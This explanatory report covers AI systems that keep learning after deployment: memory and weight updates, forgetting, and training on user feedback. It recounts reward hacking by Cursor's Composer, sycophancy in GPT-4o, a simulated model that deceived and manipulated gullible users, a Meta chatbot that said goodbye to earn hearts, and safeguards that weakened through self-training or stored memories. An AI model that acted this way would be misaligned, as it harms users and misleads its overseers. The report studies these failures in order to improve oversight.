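# AI systems that keep learning after deployment: oversight, assurance and accountability when people and machines work together

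## What does it mean for a deployed AI system to keep learning?

Continual learning is lasting change in an AI system's behaviour that comes from its own experience after release. For example, a coding assistant might learn a team's habits from the team's corrections. This matters to anyone who tests, supervises or answers for AI systems, because most methods for doing so assume that the system does not change after release.

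Many of today's AI products use a large language model, a neural network that produces text one small piece, or token, at a time. The network contains billions of numbers, called weights, which set how strongly its units act on one another and so determine its output. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divides the training of a language model into three stages. In pre-training, the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text, and the training program adjusts the weights to lower the average of −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Fine-tuning does the same with instructions paired with good answers. Alignment, the last stage, uses human judgments of the model's answers to adjust the weights towards behaviour that people prefer.

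The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the usual order of events as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. After the last training step, the developer freezes the weights, tests the system and deploys it to users. Nothing a frozen system encounters in use can change it; only its developer can replace it with a new version. Users therefore get the same system that evaluators tested, and a test report stays valid until the next version arrives. Users and evaluators must still partly trust that the system is the same, because companies disclose little about how often they change the model behind a product.

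### Where a correction can go

Suppose a coding assistant writes a line that prints an error message to the screen, and the programmer corrects it because the team sends all errors to its own logging library. A strictly frozen system that handled every message in isolation would make the same mistake a minute later. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, distinguish three levels of learning above this baseline, according to what changes.

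The lowest level is learning within one session. The correction stays in the context window, the text that the model can process at once, and every new answer takes it into account. The assistant uses the logging library for the rest of the afternoon, although its weights have not changed. When the programmer opens a new session the next morning, the window is empty and the assistant repeats the old mistake. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026), a paper on training models from logged conversations, notes that the improvement "is not retained once the feedback is removed".

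At the second level, stored-memory learning, the system has an external store. The assistant, or the software around it, writes a line such as "errors go to the team's logging library" to a file and loads the file at the start of later sessions. The model's weights don't change, but it now receives different text and so produces different code. The store may hold notes, past cases or files of reusable skills. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a commercial version called "dreaming", in which a scheduled process reviews the past sessions and memory of an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools as well as answering questions), extracts patterns and tidies the memory. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents 'dream'* (2026), the company announced the feature on 6 May 2026 to help agents identify recurring mistakes and improve over time.

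The third level is weight learning. The correction becomes a training example, and an update shifts the weights so that a call to the logging library becomes more probable. The assistant would then write the call even in an empty session with no note to consult, and it might also write it in another team's project, where it is wrong. Limiting a correction to the cases where it applies is difficult at this level. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* points out that a single remark from a user may imply several changes, each right only under certain conditions, or may give no sound basis for a lasting change. A model that reads the remark in context can work out what it applies to from the surrounding conversation, but after training the model no longer has that conversation to draw on.

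Real systems combine these levels. An assistant can learn something in a session and save it as a note, and its developer can train the model on those notes a month later.

### Between frozen and continuous

Two common practices fall between a frozen system and one that changes with every interaction. In the first, which is long established, developers collect feedback for months, train a new version on it, test that version and release it, keeping training separate from use throughout. The second automates this process. *Continuous Training in Machine Learning*, a guide for engineers from the data company Snowflake, describes training that runs at intervals, despite the name. The training process may sit idle for a week, start on a Monday night and produce a candidate model some hours later. The candidate replaces the current model only if it passes the organisation's checks.

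The other practice makes the interval between versions much shorter. Cursor, the maker of a code editor, has released new checkpoints (saved versions of a model) several times a day, each trained on how users responded to the previous ones. Each checkpoint stays fixed while in use, but over a week the programmer is working with a system that learns. This differs only in degree from releasing an occasional new version, and the useful question is how much testing the developer can do between versions. A developer with six months can repeat every test that preceded the first release, while one with five hours can run only the tests that finish in that time.

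A system's performance can also decline when the system itself hasn't changed. A coding assistant with training data up to January has no information about a library released in March. Snowflake cites a study in which accuracy fell over time in 91% of 128 pairings of models and data sets. In such cases the model is out of date, and updating it fixes the problem. In a continually learning system, the update may itself cause the problem. Engineers often call both problems "drift", so it helps to reserve "behavioural drift" for the gradual movement of a system's own behaviour away from what evaluators tested.

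### The dispute over the term

Writers disagree about which of these changes count as continual learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative reserves the term for changes in the weights, because people can delete a harmful stored document but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, uses the same narrow definition and doubts that a system can acquire a skill by passing notes to itself. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by handing each new beginner the last beginner's written remarks. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* likens a model with a memory feature to the hero of *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and has to check his tattoos.

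Pacchiardi and colleagues count all three levels as learning, including memory. Much current practice also tends to treat memory as learning. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field now largely frames continual learning as managing context, and Anthropic has advertised a session on how memory and dreaming make its agents "self-learning systems".

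The following sections use "learning" in the wider sense, which includes changes to stored memory as well as to weights, because that sense suits questions of oversight better. Supervisors have difficulty when a system no longer behaves as it did in testing, and accumulated notes can cause this just as a change in weights can. The narrow sense would also exclude most of the learning that deployed products did in 2026. The change has to last, so what an assistant picks up within a session counts only if something carries it over to later sessions, or if the session runs so long that the distinction no longer matters. The Oxford post's point about repair is still correct, so this report keeps "stored-memory learning" and "weight learning" as separate terms.

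### Catastrophic forgetting

A network uses the same weights for many purposes, so an update that improves one thing disturbs others. Researchers call the result catastrophic forgetting, which Chen and colleagues define as a sharp decline in performance on earlier tasks when a model trains on new ones. This problem is a large part of why products have relied on notes instead of weight learning.

In their formal statement of the goal, L(1) is the model's average error on the first task it learned, L(2) is its error on the second, and so on up to L(T), its error on the newest. A good continual learner keeps the sum L(1) + L(2) + … + L(T) low. An ordinary training update uses data from the newest task only, so it lowers L(T) but does nothing to stop the other terms from rising. In the running example, a month of updates on one team's code could make the assistant better at that team's work but,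 without anyone noticing, worse at a programming language the team never uses. The updates could also damage the safety behaviour that alignment training produced, because it depends on the same weights and nothing protects it.

Chen and colleagues sort the traditional remedies into three families. Rehearsal mixes old examples into the new training data so that the model keeps training on earlier tasks, but this takes storage and may require the developer to keep private data that should be deleted. Regularisation penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Architectural methods leave the old weights alone and add new ones, which protects old skills well but reduces the transfer of knowledge between tasks. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular related method, trains a small add-on, called an adapter, on top of a frozen model. Transformer compares the adapter to a sticky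 note in a cookbook and adds that no reasonable number of sticky notes will turn a cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual.

Opinions differ on how fundamental a problem catastrophic forgetting is. Researchers first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and at the start of 2026 the publication Transformer described it as just as inevitable in modern language models. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls it "totally curable" with an algorithm his group designed, in Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Sutton has a stake in the answer, since he co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously. In some cases, a model that appears to have forgotten a skill may have retained it but stopped applying it.

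### Bounded, readable and shared updates

How dangerous a system's learning is depends not only on the level at which it learns but also, to a large degree, on whether its updates are bounded, meaning that some limit stops the system from moving arbitrarily far from the version that evaluators examined. An adapter leaves the base model unchanged, and the developer can always remove it. But it limits behaviour less than one might hope, because restricting how many numbers may change does not restrict what the system then does. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested small language models with adapters that worked through simulated shopping tasks by day and trained on selected attempts at night. In one set-up, three of five runs collapsed after a single night of bad lessons.

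Kinds of learning also differ in whether people can read what has changed. The programmer's note about the logging library is in English, so a supervisor can check it in seconds, but a weight update is a long list of small numerical changes that no one can read. Memory isn't always readable either, because some systems store it as arrays of numbers instead of sentences. Google's Titans design, which Transformer describes, places a small memory network beside a frozen core model and stores new information by adjusting the small network's weights whenever it receives surprising input, so people can't read that memory either.

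Finally, an update may apply to one user or to everybody. A wrong lesson spoils only one project if the assistant's new habit stays private. A shared habit also reaches customers who follow the opposite convention, and sharing gives a hostile user a way to influence other people's assistants. But private updates are harder to test, because the developer has a different system to check for each user instead of one changed system. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider full testing after every learning step impossible for general-purpose systems that learn individually for each user.

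A deployed AI system is easiest to oversee when it learns by keeping plain notes for one person, and hardest when it updates its weights without limits for all customers. Most products fall somewhere in between.

### Why developers want it, and how far it had come by late 2026

The commercial case for continued learning starts with the fact that a frozen assistant makes the same mistake on the same codebase even after a hundred corrections. Retraining from scratch would fix that, but Chen and colleagues call it prohibitively expensive for frequent updates. Much of a company's know-how is also known only to a few experts and appears in no training set. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) connects this with a McKinsey survey of 1,719 executives, of whom 80% reported that AI had made them more productive but only 37% that it had contributed anything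 to their organisation's earnings. Other causes could explain that gap, but start-ups in this field aim to close it.

Patel argues more generally that a model can learn some kinds of work only by doing them. Developers train models on tasks that a computer can replay thousands of times in parallel, but nobody can replay a court case or an election campaign that way. Serving users takes 30 to 50% of a laboratory's computing power and does not improve the model. Patel thinks longer context windows will not solve this because they store knowledge inefficiently. His example is Llama 3 70B, an openly available model with 70 billion 16-bit weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens. That is about 0.075 bits of weight per training token. In the context window, the same model needs 320 kilobytes of working memory per token, about 35 million times as much.

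Others think that notes and long contexts will be enough. The forum post *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that these will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027 simply because models are getting better at handling them. However, it also reports that one model, Kimi K2.5, kept bringing up a stored note when it was irrelevant. The researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Transformer, expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning "for free".

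By late 2026, learning through stored memory was an ordinary product feature. Hornstein reported in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that ChatGPT remembered details about its users and that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, took notes on their preferences and feedback. Learning by updating a model's weights was much less advanced. Transformer reported that Sholto Douglas of Anthropic had predicted continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026. Yet in October an opinion column in Mint, *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?*, still described the weights of released models as static, and in December Tech.eu wrote that the models businesses use must be guided repeatedly, "as though they were new employees".

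Patel says the laboratories are held back because weight updates need a great many examples. This fits the existing products better than the Mint columnist's suggestion that safety concerns are probably the only obstacle. The systems that do learn this way learn one task from all their users. Cursor's autocomplete model, for example, trains on which edits users accept, across more than 400 million requests a day. One person's working week produces far less data. Research suggests this obstacle may not last. Mint reports on a technique from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which a model writes its own training notes and updates its weights from them. A model with one billion weights went from solving none of the puzzles in a test set to solving over 70%.

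Investors have put money into the middle ground. Trajectory, a start-up about a year old, retrains open models for business customers using feedback from their staff and users. UA.News' *Trajectory raises $45M in Series A round* reports a valuation of $300 million and names the legal AI company Harvey as a client. On its sales page, *The plural of intelligence*, Noeri offers AI systems that learn from every task, failure and correction, and announces $110 million in funding. Devotion AI Labs leaves the large model frozen and trains a second, smaller system on how an organisation works, which then rewrites prompts before they reach the large model. Funding is evidence of demand, but little evidence of how well these systems work.

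### People as the source of training data

Much of what these systems learn on the job comes from the people around them. A press release from Datawizz (2026), which sells software that turns people's actions into training signals, gives the clearest account of the process. When a support worker edits a reply that the model suggested, the software records a preference for the edited text over the original. When a customer reopens a ticket, the earlier answer becomes a negative example. Infobae's *La nueva apuesta de exinvestigadores de Apple y Google* (2026) explains that Decagon, a customer-service company and a client of Trajectory, draws on the conversations that its AI could not resolve and had to pass to a human operator. Some people teach more deliberately, such as the lawyers and doctors whom Trajectory lets set the criteria for a good answer. One of Trajectory's founders maintains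 that such human involvement makes the method safer than letting AI systems improve themselves alone, but that depends on how good the human signals are.

Many of these people teach the system without intending to. The support worker who edits a reply wants to send a correct one. In the law firm that the Mint columnist imagines, the model would learn from every correction a partner makes to an associate's draft. It would then treat remarks meant only for that associate as rules for later cases.

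Kongsilp examined what happens when the signal is only courtesy. Each model in the experiments attempted 30 tasks a day, a judge selected the attempts worth learning from, and the adapter trained on those overnight. Kongsilp ran 127 such "lives", some a year long, with different judges. In a customer-service simulation, the judge was a separate model that correctly read the customers' reactions. Even so, 80% of the attempts it selected were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent, because the customers could not see whether the agent had done what they asked. The customers were simulated and the models very small, so the percentage will not carry over to a commercial assistant. The same problem could easily occur there, though, since many real users also thank an assistant before checking its work.

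## What happens when a product learns from its users' reactions?

Kongsilp's experiments used simulated customers, but several companies have trained models on the reactions of real users and published some of the results. They all used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, a program gives the attempt a score called the reward, and an update adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In these products, the score came at least partly from what users did next.

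### How Cursor turns editing into a reward

Cursor started with Tab, its autocomplete model, which proposes the programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion has a chance p of acceptance, showing it earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, or p − 0.25. Training on this reward therefore teaches the model to show nothing when the chance of acceptance is below 25%. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's length. The new version of Tab made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

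The mathematics of the update explains why Cursor releases new versions so often. The training program estimates

∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a)],

where θ stands for the weights, s for the state of the programmer's code, a for the suggestion, π for the probability the model gave to that suggestion, and R for the reward. In words, the program finds the direction in which the weights would have to move to make each suggestion more probable, multiplies it by the reward and averages the results. The estimate is correct only if the suggestions came from the current weights. After one update they no longer do, so Cursor has to put the new checkpoint in front of users to collect data for the next step. In September 2025 that took between one and a half and two hours.

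Composer, Cursor's coding agent, takes on larger jobs, reading files, running commands and editing code across a project. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 company post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor extended live training to it. The editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint, and Cursor converts billions of tokens from these interactions into rewards, which it uses to adjust all the model's weights. Cursor then runs the updated model through automated tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, and releases it if there is no significant decline. The cycle takes about five hours. Developers usually train coding agents in simulated environments, which reproduce a computer much better than they reproduce the person supervising the agent. Live training avoids that problem by using the responses of real users.

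Cursor checked the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares them with users of the old one. Composer's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency, the delay before a response, fell by 10.3%. The post gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures are probably close to the signals Cursor trained Composer to improve, so they show that the training affected users' reactions as intended but are weaker evidence that the code improved.

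### Two loopholes in Composer's reward

Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving what it was meant to measure. Jackson and colleagues disclose two cases.

The first concerned tool calls, the structured commands with which Composer reads a file or runs a program. Some calls are malformed, so nothing runs, and Cursor originally discarded these examples from training. On a task that Composer usually fails, a valid attempt tends to end in a negative reward, and training makes such attempts less probable. A broken call brought no penalty. Since the probabilities of all possible actions must add up to one, making valid attempts less probable makes broken calls more probable, even if no update ever rewards them. The post describes Composer as breaking calls deliberately, but this effect is enough to produce the habit without any intention. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken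 calls as negative examples. The post does not explain how the engineers discovered the problem.

The second case involved clarifying questions. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and a reply that only asks a question contains no code to penalise. The post gives no formula, but Tab's simplified numbers show the incentive. An edit with a 20% chance of acceptance earns −0.05 on average, while doing nothing earns 0. Doing nothing is right for an autocomplete tool in that situation, but Composer's users had asked for work, and it learned in training to put off risky edits by asking about them. Cursor wanted some questions, because instructions are often ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant that the incentive to ask never reversed. Without a correction, the editing rate would have fallen steeply. Cursor's monitoring detected the decline, and the engineers changed the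 reward function.

Each checkpoint had presumably passed the test suite before release. A suite that checks whether a model can write correct code may easily miss a change in how often it writes code.

### Do real users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, because a model can exploit any weakness in how the company collects data and turns it into rewards. But they argue that it is also more likely to be caught, because real users have work to finish and object when it goes wrong, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score. If the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the product, and each attempted hack helps the company find a flaw in its training setup.

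In both of Cursor's examples, the reward did not capture what users wanted. Users who met a broken tool call may well have been annoyed, but the pipeline discarded those examples, so their annoyance had no effect on training. In the other example, the model's questions sounded reasonable, so users had little to object to, and the problem became visible only in editing rates across many conversations. Pressure from users works when they notice the harm soon and react in a way that the system records, as they can when code won't run. But code with a hidden security flaw can stay in a project for months and be counted as a success throughout.

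Most of Composer's feedback arrives within an hour of the edit. Cursor expects longer tasks to bring rarer but clearer feedback, because users will judge finished work. But when one reward covers hundreds of thousands of tokens, it is hard to tell which step led to it, as Cursor's *Composer 2.5* describes for a later model.

All of this is the company's own account. Only Cursor has the data, and it could report only the hacks it had found.

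### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sometimes users like the harmful behaviour, as happened with ChatGPT. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version was noticeably sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, treats sycophancy as a form of reward hacking. Many developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict people's ratings, and it can come to score answers higher when they mirror the user's views.

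According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But in OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

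How much the thumbs signal contributed remains uncertain. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites an OpenAI model designer, Aidan McLaughlin, who attributed unintended effects to the system message at launch. A system message is a set of instructions the developer places before every conversation, and the developer can change it without retraining the model.

The update generally did well in OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, and the small group of users in the A/B test liked it. No deployment test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the favourable user signals, a decision it later called wrong. According to a New York Times investigation reported by The Decoder, a technology news site, a candidate labelled "HH" won the A/B tests because users came back more often,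 while the team responsible for the model's tone warned that it was too sycophantic. OpenAI says in its post that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. The accounts differ on how clear the warning was, but in both, OpenAI gave more weight to user metrics than to the concerns raised.

The A/B test could not have corrected the reward, because it relied on much the same evidence. Thumbs ratings had helped to train the model, and the test results were also partly based on them. If people give flattering answers a thumbs-up, a more flattering model scores well in both training and the test.

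The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI responded by changing the system message late on Sunday. On Monday 28 April it started a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback may not have removed the whole problem, because one of the first signs appeared before the rollout. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the Times investigation, dates that sign to March, when company leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had.

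This was a periodic update, so GPT-4o's weights did not change as people talked to it. The episode still matters for continual learning because users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings affect a model's weights in the same way however often it is updated. OpenAI's expert testers spend significant time with each new model, so a five-hour cycle would rule out hands-on checks like theirs. The company also needed two days of live monitoring to recognise the problem, and Cursor's process could produce nine checkpoints in that time. If the same change in tone had arrived in nine small steps, no single update would have stood out as the one to reverse.

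### What OpenAI changed afterwards

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. In a fuller post-mortem on 2 May, it committed to blocking launches over behaviour or personality problems even when A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its deployment process, consider a trial phase with volunteers, and announce even subtle updates. OpenAI did not promise in either statement to stop training on users' ratings.

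Later figures suggest that sycophancy fell. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* lists less sycophancy among the advances of GPT-5, released in August 2025. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, quotes the measurements. On a fixed set of prompts, the score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced an evaluation for emotional reliance on the chatbot. It also reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut undesirable responses to people in distress by 65 to 80%.

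The company took these measurements itself, and a test can count only the sycophancy it is designed to detect. The LessWrong commentary welcomes the improvement but raises the concern that suppressing obvious sycophancy will leave subtler forms that users do not detect.

### An earlier experiment on users who can be manipulated

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied how far user ratings could change a model's behaviour. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and other language models supplied the ratings those users might give. Training then made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

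The conversations covered four situations. Some users wanted a therapist to support a harmful wish, such as returning to drugs, and others asked whether to try something harmful for the first time. A third group asked political questions. The fourth wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error visible only to the model.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When all the simulated users rewarded such behaviour, the model encouraged drug use and agreed with extreme political opinions. In the booking conversations, it claimed the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

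The team then made the therapy setting more realistic by dividing users into a "gameable" group, who gave good ratings for harmful encouragement, and a majority who did not. Even when only 2% were gameable, the model learned to encourage that group while giving everyone else sensible advice. The reason is visible in the average reward. If g is the gameable share, the average is

g × (reward from gameable users) + (1 − g) × (reward from everyone else).

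A model that had to treat all users alike would lose approval overall if it pleased the gullible 2% at the expense of the other 98%. But people reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation, so a model can learn to please each group separately. If few users are gullible, the model may learn this more slowly, but its best strategy stays the same. In the main experiment by Williams and colleagues, the background text openly suggested which users were gullible, but the effect persisted when they removed that hint.

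Two obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing in conventional safety examples had little effect in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training helped in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the lies, but the trained model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which the filter was less able to recognise. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change, and when 2% of users were gameable, they showed no difference from the original model. Adding safety data improved some test scores while the harmful behaviour continued.

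The experiment involved no real users. The largest model had 27 billion weights, and all the models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. The researchers also designed the ratings so that harmful replies would score higher. The results therefore show how training on such ratings affects a model, but provide little evidence of how often people give them.

Some users give misleading feedback on purpose. The usual example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day, after people got it to post racist messages. However, it is unclear how much of this behaviour Tay learned from users. Some of the worst posts came from users who told Tay to repeat their words, which requires no learning, and Microsoft never published a detailed account of what caused the rest.

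### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

Meta has since published tests with real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict which replies from the company's chatbot would receive a heart. Users put hearts on only about 0.1% of messages. The team then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight they gave predicted hearts alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They tested each version on at least a million live prompts.

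| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The goodbyes are a simple case of reward hacking in public use. People tend to give a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have one in the training data. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who had not finished. Both of the Meta versions trained on hearts also asked too few follow-up questions, about half as many as the baseline, whereas Composer's reward had made questions too attractive. The predictor also gave lower scores to some proper refusals, because few people send a heart when a chatbot declines a request. The team relied on the separate safety reward to counteract this.

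Judged by hearts alone, the third version was the best of the three. Its gain amounted to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages.

A second Meta team worked on the characters that people can chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions, eight of them released after the public launch in July 2024. The team aimed to increase engagement, measured by how many people used the characters and how much they used them. Seven of the eight releases raised engagement, but version 12 did not. On prompts from user traffic, the reward model preferred version 12's replies to those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50 to 65%, yet the amount of use per active user fell by 2.9%. Training had produced replies that people liked less than the reward model's scores suggested. The team now treats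 a preference rate above 65% as a warning.

The reward models also became outdated quickly. When Nie and colleagues tested the models on later batches of interactive chats, the models predicted annotators' preferences only about 50 to 55% of the time, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. A company that keeps training a chatbot therefore has to keep retraining its reward model. The team concluded that models of thumbs-up ratings and similar user signals were unsuitable as direct targets for reinforcement learning, partly because users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, amid thanks and flattery. The team used those signals only to help rank candidate replies for other training.

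### What approval measures and what it misses

A thumbs-up records how an exchange seemed to one person at one moment, given what that person could see. This is useful information. Han and colleagues found that users whose first-day feedback had a share of hearts ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. But the GPT-4o episode showed that whether users return is a poor measure of whether they benefit. The people who react are also a small and unusual sample. At Meta, hearts were concentrated in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, but training on them also changed the chatbot's tone in other kinds of conversation.

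The best evidence on harm that users fail to notice comes from Anthropic's records. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated classifier to look for conversations with Claude that could distort a person's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe potential to distort beliefs, the most common severe risk, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million ordinary conversations. In a separate set of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

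The researchers then looked at rated conversations with signs that harm had actually occurred. Where people had acted against their own values or judgment, for example by sending a message the model had drafted, ratings were well below average and users often expressed regret. Where people had adopted false beliefs, ratings stayed above average. Approval fell only when users recognised the harm. This evidence is observational and comes from people who chose to leave a rating, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. Still, it suggests that some real users, like those in the 2024 simulation, give ratings that can be gamed.

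A company can add other standards to the reward, as OpenAI and Meta both did. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a network that scores replies, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used it to choose among up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. This barely changed the rate of such answers. Anthropic's training had apparently removed most of the incentive for disempowering answers seen in raw ratings, but it had not created a reliable incentive against them.

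Users' words carry more information than their clicks, because a message such as "you forgot the date" identifies the mistake and a thumbs-down does not. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) presents a method that compares a model's original reply with what the model would have written had it already seen the user's next message, and trains it on the difference. Training on real conversations from WildChat, a public collection, improved alignment and instruction-following without damaging other abilities. But users can correct only the mistakes they notice, and a traveller who believes that a failed booking went through has no reason to send a correction.

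## Can a system lose its safeguards through ordinary learning?

In the products described so far, learning went wrong because the reward was flawed. People rewarded flattery, or the score didn't account for broken tool calls. A system can also lose its safeguards while learning from harmless tasks that it completes correctly. These safeguards are habits it learned in alignment training, such as refusing to write malicious software or avoiding a suspicious website.

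*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) calls such side effects of learning "misevolution" and examines them in an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow. A change to the model is weight learning, and a change to the memory is stored-memory learning. The tools are small programs that the agent writes or downloads and then reuses. The workflow is the sequence of steps that one or more copies of a model follow to handle a task.

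They summarise the learning in one rule:

θ' = f(θ, τ, r).

Here θ covers all four parts of the agent, not only the weights as in Cursor's formula. τ is the record of what the agent did on a task, and r is the feedback, which may come from the environment or the agent's own assessment. The learning procedure f takes these three and produces a changed agent, θ', which handles the next task. Designers choose f to maximize total performance over many tasks. Unless they count safety as part of performance, weakening a safeguard does not in itself lower that total.

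### Self-training on harmless code

In Absolute-Zero, a training method for language models, one model alternates between inventing coding problems and solving them, and a program checks the answers by running the code. No users take part, so this is only a rough stand-in for a product that updates its weights after deployment. Shao and colleagues took four models that other researchers had trained this way and compared them with the original versions. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, the share of safe responses fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points. The two models specialised in coding refused just under a third of requests for malicious software before self-training, but only 0.6% and 5.0% afterwards. Both also improved at other work, with the smaller one's score on a mathematics test rising from 54.0% to 72.6%.

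The team ran the training on two models for 200 steps and repeated the HarmBench test every ten steps to track the loss of safeguards. Safety declined gradually.

A different method, SEAgent, trains a model to operate a computer by setting it harder tasks as it improves. Before training, the agent refused to insert a horrifying picture into a video to frighten viewers, but afterwards it opened the editing software and started. Across 140 risky tasks, the rate of unsafe outcomes rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. The rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing websites but fell on tasks involving human-verification tests.

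Catastrophic forgetting is a plausible explanation, because safeguards depend on the same weights as the model's other abilities. The team found no better explanation in the training data. The problems and solutions they inspected from one Absolute-Zero model were ordinary coding tasks, with nothing explicitly harmful. They then trained the original model to imitate the correct solutions, without reinforcement learning. Its share of safe responses on HarmBench fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, while the usual method lowered it to 63.5%. In this model, at least, safeguards weakened even without explicitly harmful examples or reinforcement learning.

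### Why harmless memories weaken refusals

Forgetting cannot explain a loss of safeguards when a model's weights stay the same. In their memory experiment, Shao and colleagues had SE-Agent, a coding agent using the model Qwen3-Coder-480B, work on 50 ordinary software problems over three rounds and distill strategies from its own attempts. They then gave the model 160 requests for malicious code, with and without those strategies in its prompt.

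The model refused 99.4% of the requests without them and 54.4% with them. The attack success rate, the share of requests that produced the harmful result, rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases, the model neither refused nor fully succeeded. The 45% reduction in refusals reported in the paper's introduction is a drop of 45 percentage points, from 159 refusals to 87.

Besides the lessons, however, the longer prompt included an instruction to draw on earlier successes, and length alone can affect how a model behaves. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether length mattered. They gave seven models memories drawn only from harmless web and household tasks, and all seven became less safe on every benchmark. On BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful tasks for agents that use a web browser, GPT-4o's attack success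 rate rose from 37% to 50% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17% to 23%. The team then repeated the test with a second memory system and compared the memories with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's rate was 51% with the memories and 38% with the extra instructions, and Claude's was 22% and 17%, so the content of the memories caused most of the change. These effects are much smaller than the 45-point fall in SE-Agent's refusals, so their size must depend heavily on the model, the memory and the test.

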